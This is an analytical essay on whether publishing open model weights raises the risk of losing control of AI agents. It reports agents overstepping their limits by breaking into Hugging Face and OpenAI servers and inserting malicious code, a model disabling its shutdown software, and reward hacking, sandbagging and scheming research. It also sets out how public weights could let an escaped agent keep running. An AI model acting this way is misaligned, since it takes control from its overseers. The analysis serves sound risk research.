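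The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* divides self-replication into four parts: obtaining the weights, obtaining computing power, starting a copy, and keeping the copy running. On 11 tests covering these parts, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

Those models did best at obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to start copies of themselves and to keep access to the machines running them. The tests were simplified versions of real tasks, and the Institute thought it unlikely that models could replicate in real conditions. It had no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to replicate.

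The report covers models released up to October 2025, so it excludes the much stronger systems of 2026. It put open models four to eight months behind closed ones on general measures. If the same lag applied to these skills, open-weight models would have reached the 60% level by about spring 2026.

An average of 60% does not mean that a model would complete all four parts 60% of the time. The invented figures below show why, and how much public weights could matter. Each percentage is the chance that the model completes that part once it has completed the earlier ones.

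| Part | Poorly guarded weights | Well-guarded weights | Public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain computing power | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Obtain the weights | 80% | 5% | 100% |
| Start a copy | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Keep it running | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| All four | 7.2% | 0.45% | 9% |

If the weights are poorly guarded, the four parts of the sequence each have a 60% chance of success on average, but the whole sequence has only a 7.2% chance. Publishing those weights would raise that chance to 9%. If the weights are well guarded, publishing them would raise the chance twentyfold. How much risk a release adds therefore depends on how well the developer would otherwise have protected the weights, and keeping a model closed reduces the risk less if the company has poor security.

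Hardware requirements would also slow a large model's spread. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026), even the compressed version of Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes of graphics memory, which eight Nvidia H200 chips can provide. At the $2.50 per chip-hour used earlier, each copy would cost $480 a day to run. An agent would have to keep earning or stealing that much without the hardware's owner noticing. A small model could run in far more places, but would be worse at everything else it needed to do.

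### What the incidents of 2026 show

The best-documented incidents of 2026 involved closed models used by their developers or official testers. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI had reduced its models' guardrails and asked for "advanced exploitation" for the hacking test that led to the July break-in at Hugging Face. The agents apparently broke in to find information that would help them with the test.

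Most of the activity came from IM1, an internal research prototype, according to International Business Times UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and gained full control of one. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a conference in November that they had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure.

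OpenAI could monitor these models and switch them off, which no open-weight developer could have done. But the ability to switch off a model is of little use until someone notices a problem, and OpenAI detected unusual activity only on 19 July, six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face ended.

In August, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in its tests had acted against real people and organisations. The agents used Anthropic's Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*. Fortune (2026) reports that some of the agents created fake profiles and attacked service providers, and that one tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. OpenAI disclosed a smaller incident on 18 November. Hindustan Times reports that one of OpenAI's agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised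 recipient, but never ran them.

The break-in meets the definition of loss of control because the people responsible for the agents did not direct it and did not stop it while it was happening. OpenAI described its agents' actions as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test. Some commentators doubt that any of this should be called loss of control. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* sees little evidence that the Hugging Face agents acted of their own volition. That may well be right, but an agent can be out of control without having volition.

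Other suspected cases appear to have had ordinary technical causes. After outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator in November, the Homeland Security Secretary repeated a contact's suspicion that superintelligence was to blame. International Business Times UK reports that the causes appear to have been a network-capacity issue, a software bug and a router installation.

### What they imply about open weights

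Supporters of open release can fairly point out that keeping weights private prevented none of these incidents. IM1 was not public in any form, so a ban on publishing weights would have made no difference. If the danger comes mainly from the strongest systems inside the leading companies, a government worried about losing control of AI should start with those systems.

Many specialists seem to associate open weights more with misuse than with loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats open weights chiefly as a misuse problem, and discusses loss of control together with the automation of AI development at the frontier. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of the risks they assess for open-weight models because they see "no substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse than closed release does. They say they will add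 it if such evidence appears.

However, the record of incidents is a poor basis for comparing open and closed models. Developers of closed models have the strongest models, run them in demanding hacking tests, keep detailed logs and sometimes publish what went wrong. A person whose downloaded agent misbehaves may never notice, and has no obligation to tell anyone. We should therefore expect to hear about more incidents with closed models even if open ones caused just as much trouble.

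The underlying behaviour also occurs in open-weight models. DeepSeek's technical report on V4.1-Flash describes reward hacking during training, in which a model gets a high score by cheating at its task. Agents occasionally did this by exploiting newly published vulnerabilities, according to TNW's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*, which relays The Decoder's reading of the report.

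Open weights would also have mattered if the July incident had gone further. An agent often runs its commands on one machine while the model directing it runs on another. If the agent escapes from the first machine, it still depends on the second, so the developer can stop it by shutting down the model. If the weights are public, however, the agent could in principle download them to any sufficiently powerful machine it had taken over. It would then no longer need its original server, so the same mistake by the operator would be harder to undo.

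Open models are weaker than the best closed ones, which gives some protection. Apollo Research found that more capable models schemed more often and in more sophisticated ways, although the results varied a lot between tasks. A weaker model may therefore be less likely to try to evade control and less able to succeed. But this protection is temporary, because open models lag by only months and keep improving.

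### DeepSeek's shutdown test

Fangcun AI's shutdown tests of V4.1-Flash come closest to the case of a careless operator. The model disabled the shutdown software 39% of the time after a warning, but 2% of the time when told to allow the shutdown. Fangcun's researchers wrote that the model's "drive to finish the job can still override caution".

The low second figure is encouraging because operators can easily add such an instruction, but it only helps if they know they need it. If all operators faced the situation in the test and half of them had added the instruction, the overall rate would still be about 20%. A company that runs the model as a service could add the instruction for all its customers, whereas someone with a private copy has to think to add it.

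The tests do not show that publishing the weights caused the behaviour or made it worse. Fangcun used DeepSeek's own service and the unmodified model. Its chief executive, Li Xiaojian, told Global Times that the results reflect problems common to large models, and the model approached or matched leading closed models in several areas. Even with the shutdown software disabled, an attentive operator could still turn off the computer.

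The model often seemed to recognise the tests, so it might behave better or worse in ordinary use. Work on other models gives some reason to expect worse. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that suppressing a model's awareness of testing increased its covert harmful behaviour, while strengthening that awareness reduced it. If V4.1-Flash responds in the same way, 39% is too low for ordinary use. But a model might also treat an obviously staged shutdown as a puzzle to solve, which would make 39% too high.

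### Apollo's tests of Inkling

Only a summary of the results of Apollo's pre-release tests of Inkling is public. Thinking Machines says in its model card that it evaluated the model's ability to act as an agent, its strategic deception and its potential for sabotage, and found it "materially below frontier capabilities". The card gives no figures for these tests. In early September, Apollo's *Scheming research* page, which lists its findings on many other models, had no entry for Inkling.

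The finding is also relative to the best closed models of July, and a model could be well below those and still be good at sabotage. In February, Apollo reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex had scored nearly perfectly on Apollo's tests of sabotaging AI research and had outperformed the human baselines. However, Apollo found no evidence in July that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than earlier models, so being close to the frontier does not by itself make a model uncontrollable.

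The card also describes weapons and hacking tests on versions with their refusals suppressed, but it mentions no such versions in its account of loss of control. It is therefore unclear from the card how a modified Inkling would behave, which matters more for a public model than for one that stays on its developer's servers.

### Whether outsiders can make models safer

Publishing weights could also reduce the risk by helping researchers learn how to control models. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that judging a model by its answers is becoming less reliable, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and adjust their behaviour. Evaluators therefore need to examine what happens inside the model, which they can do without the developer's permission if the weights are open.

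The UK AI Security Institute has tried this approach on sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly in a test. It trained small programs to detect signs of sandbagging in a model's internal activity and compared them with monitors that read only the model's output and written reasoning. On small models, the internal detectors worked well at every level of difficulty, while the other monitors became less accurate on harder tasks. Both were less accurate on a larger model doing a more complex task. Research on small models is useful, but its results may not carry over to the systems people worry about most.

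This is a good argument for publishing many models, but a weaker one for publishing the most dangerous. A developer can give selected researchers access to a closed model's internals, which is what Apollo is asking for. But public release also gives access to researchers the company would not have chosen, including its critics.

### What remains without deliberate misuse

Excluding misuse from this risk leaves out most of the people who would set an agent loose on purpose. People who would do so out of curiosity or idealism remain, and a developer cannot stop them once they have the weights. The rest of the added risk comes from careless operators and systems that might spread by themselves.

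For careless operators, the effect depends on how many people would move from a supervised service to a private copy:

Uncontrolled incidents = agents × chance that an agent seriously oversteps × chance that nobody stops it in time

Suppose 100,000 agents are running and one in a hundred seriously oversteps its limits each year, for a total of 1,000 cases. If all the agents run on supervised services that fail to stop 5% of these cases, there are 50 incidents. Now suppose a tenth of the agents move to private machines, whose owners fail to stop 20%. There are then 45 incidents on the services and 20 on private machines, or 65 in all. These figures are invented, but they show that open release can add to the total even if most agents stay on supervised services. Most of the extra incidents would probably be small, such as deleted files or a breach at one company.

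The lack of a central off switch would matter most if a model spread itself, because people might never find all the copies. This case also has the least evidence. No test described here shows an open-weight model sustaining copies of itself in the real world, or trying to without being told to. For the models already public, the risk of losing control without misuse therefore seems much smaller than the risk from misuse.

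Developers disagree about how to respond to such thin evidence. DeepSeek includes loss of control among the risks it assesses before publishing weights. Z.ai and Concordia AI plan to wait for evidence that open release increases this risk. Tse and colleagues themselves stress that nobody can reverse a release, so waiting is less reasonable here than for a risk that a developer can correct later. If the evidence is a public model that spreads by itself, it will be too late to withhold that model.

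Amodei wrote in September that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm of misaligned agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His forecast is unproven, and he heads a company that sells closed models. If he is right, and open-weight models stay four to seven months behind as they did in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, people could download a model with that ability between July 2027 and April 2028. A swarm that depended on a closed model would stop when the developer shut off its servers, unless the agents had stolen the weights. But a swarm using public weights could keep running on any hijacked machine with enough memory, which for today's largest models means data-centre servers, not home computers.
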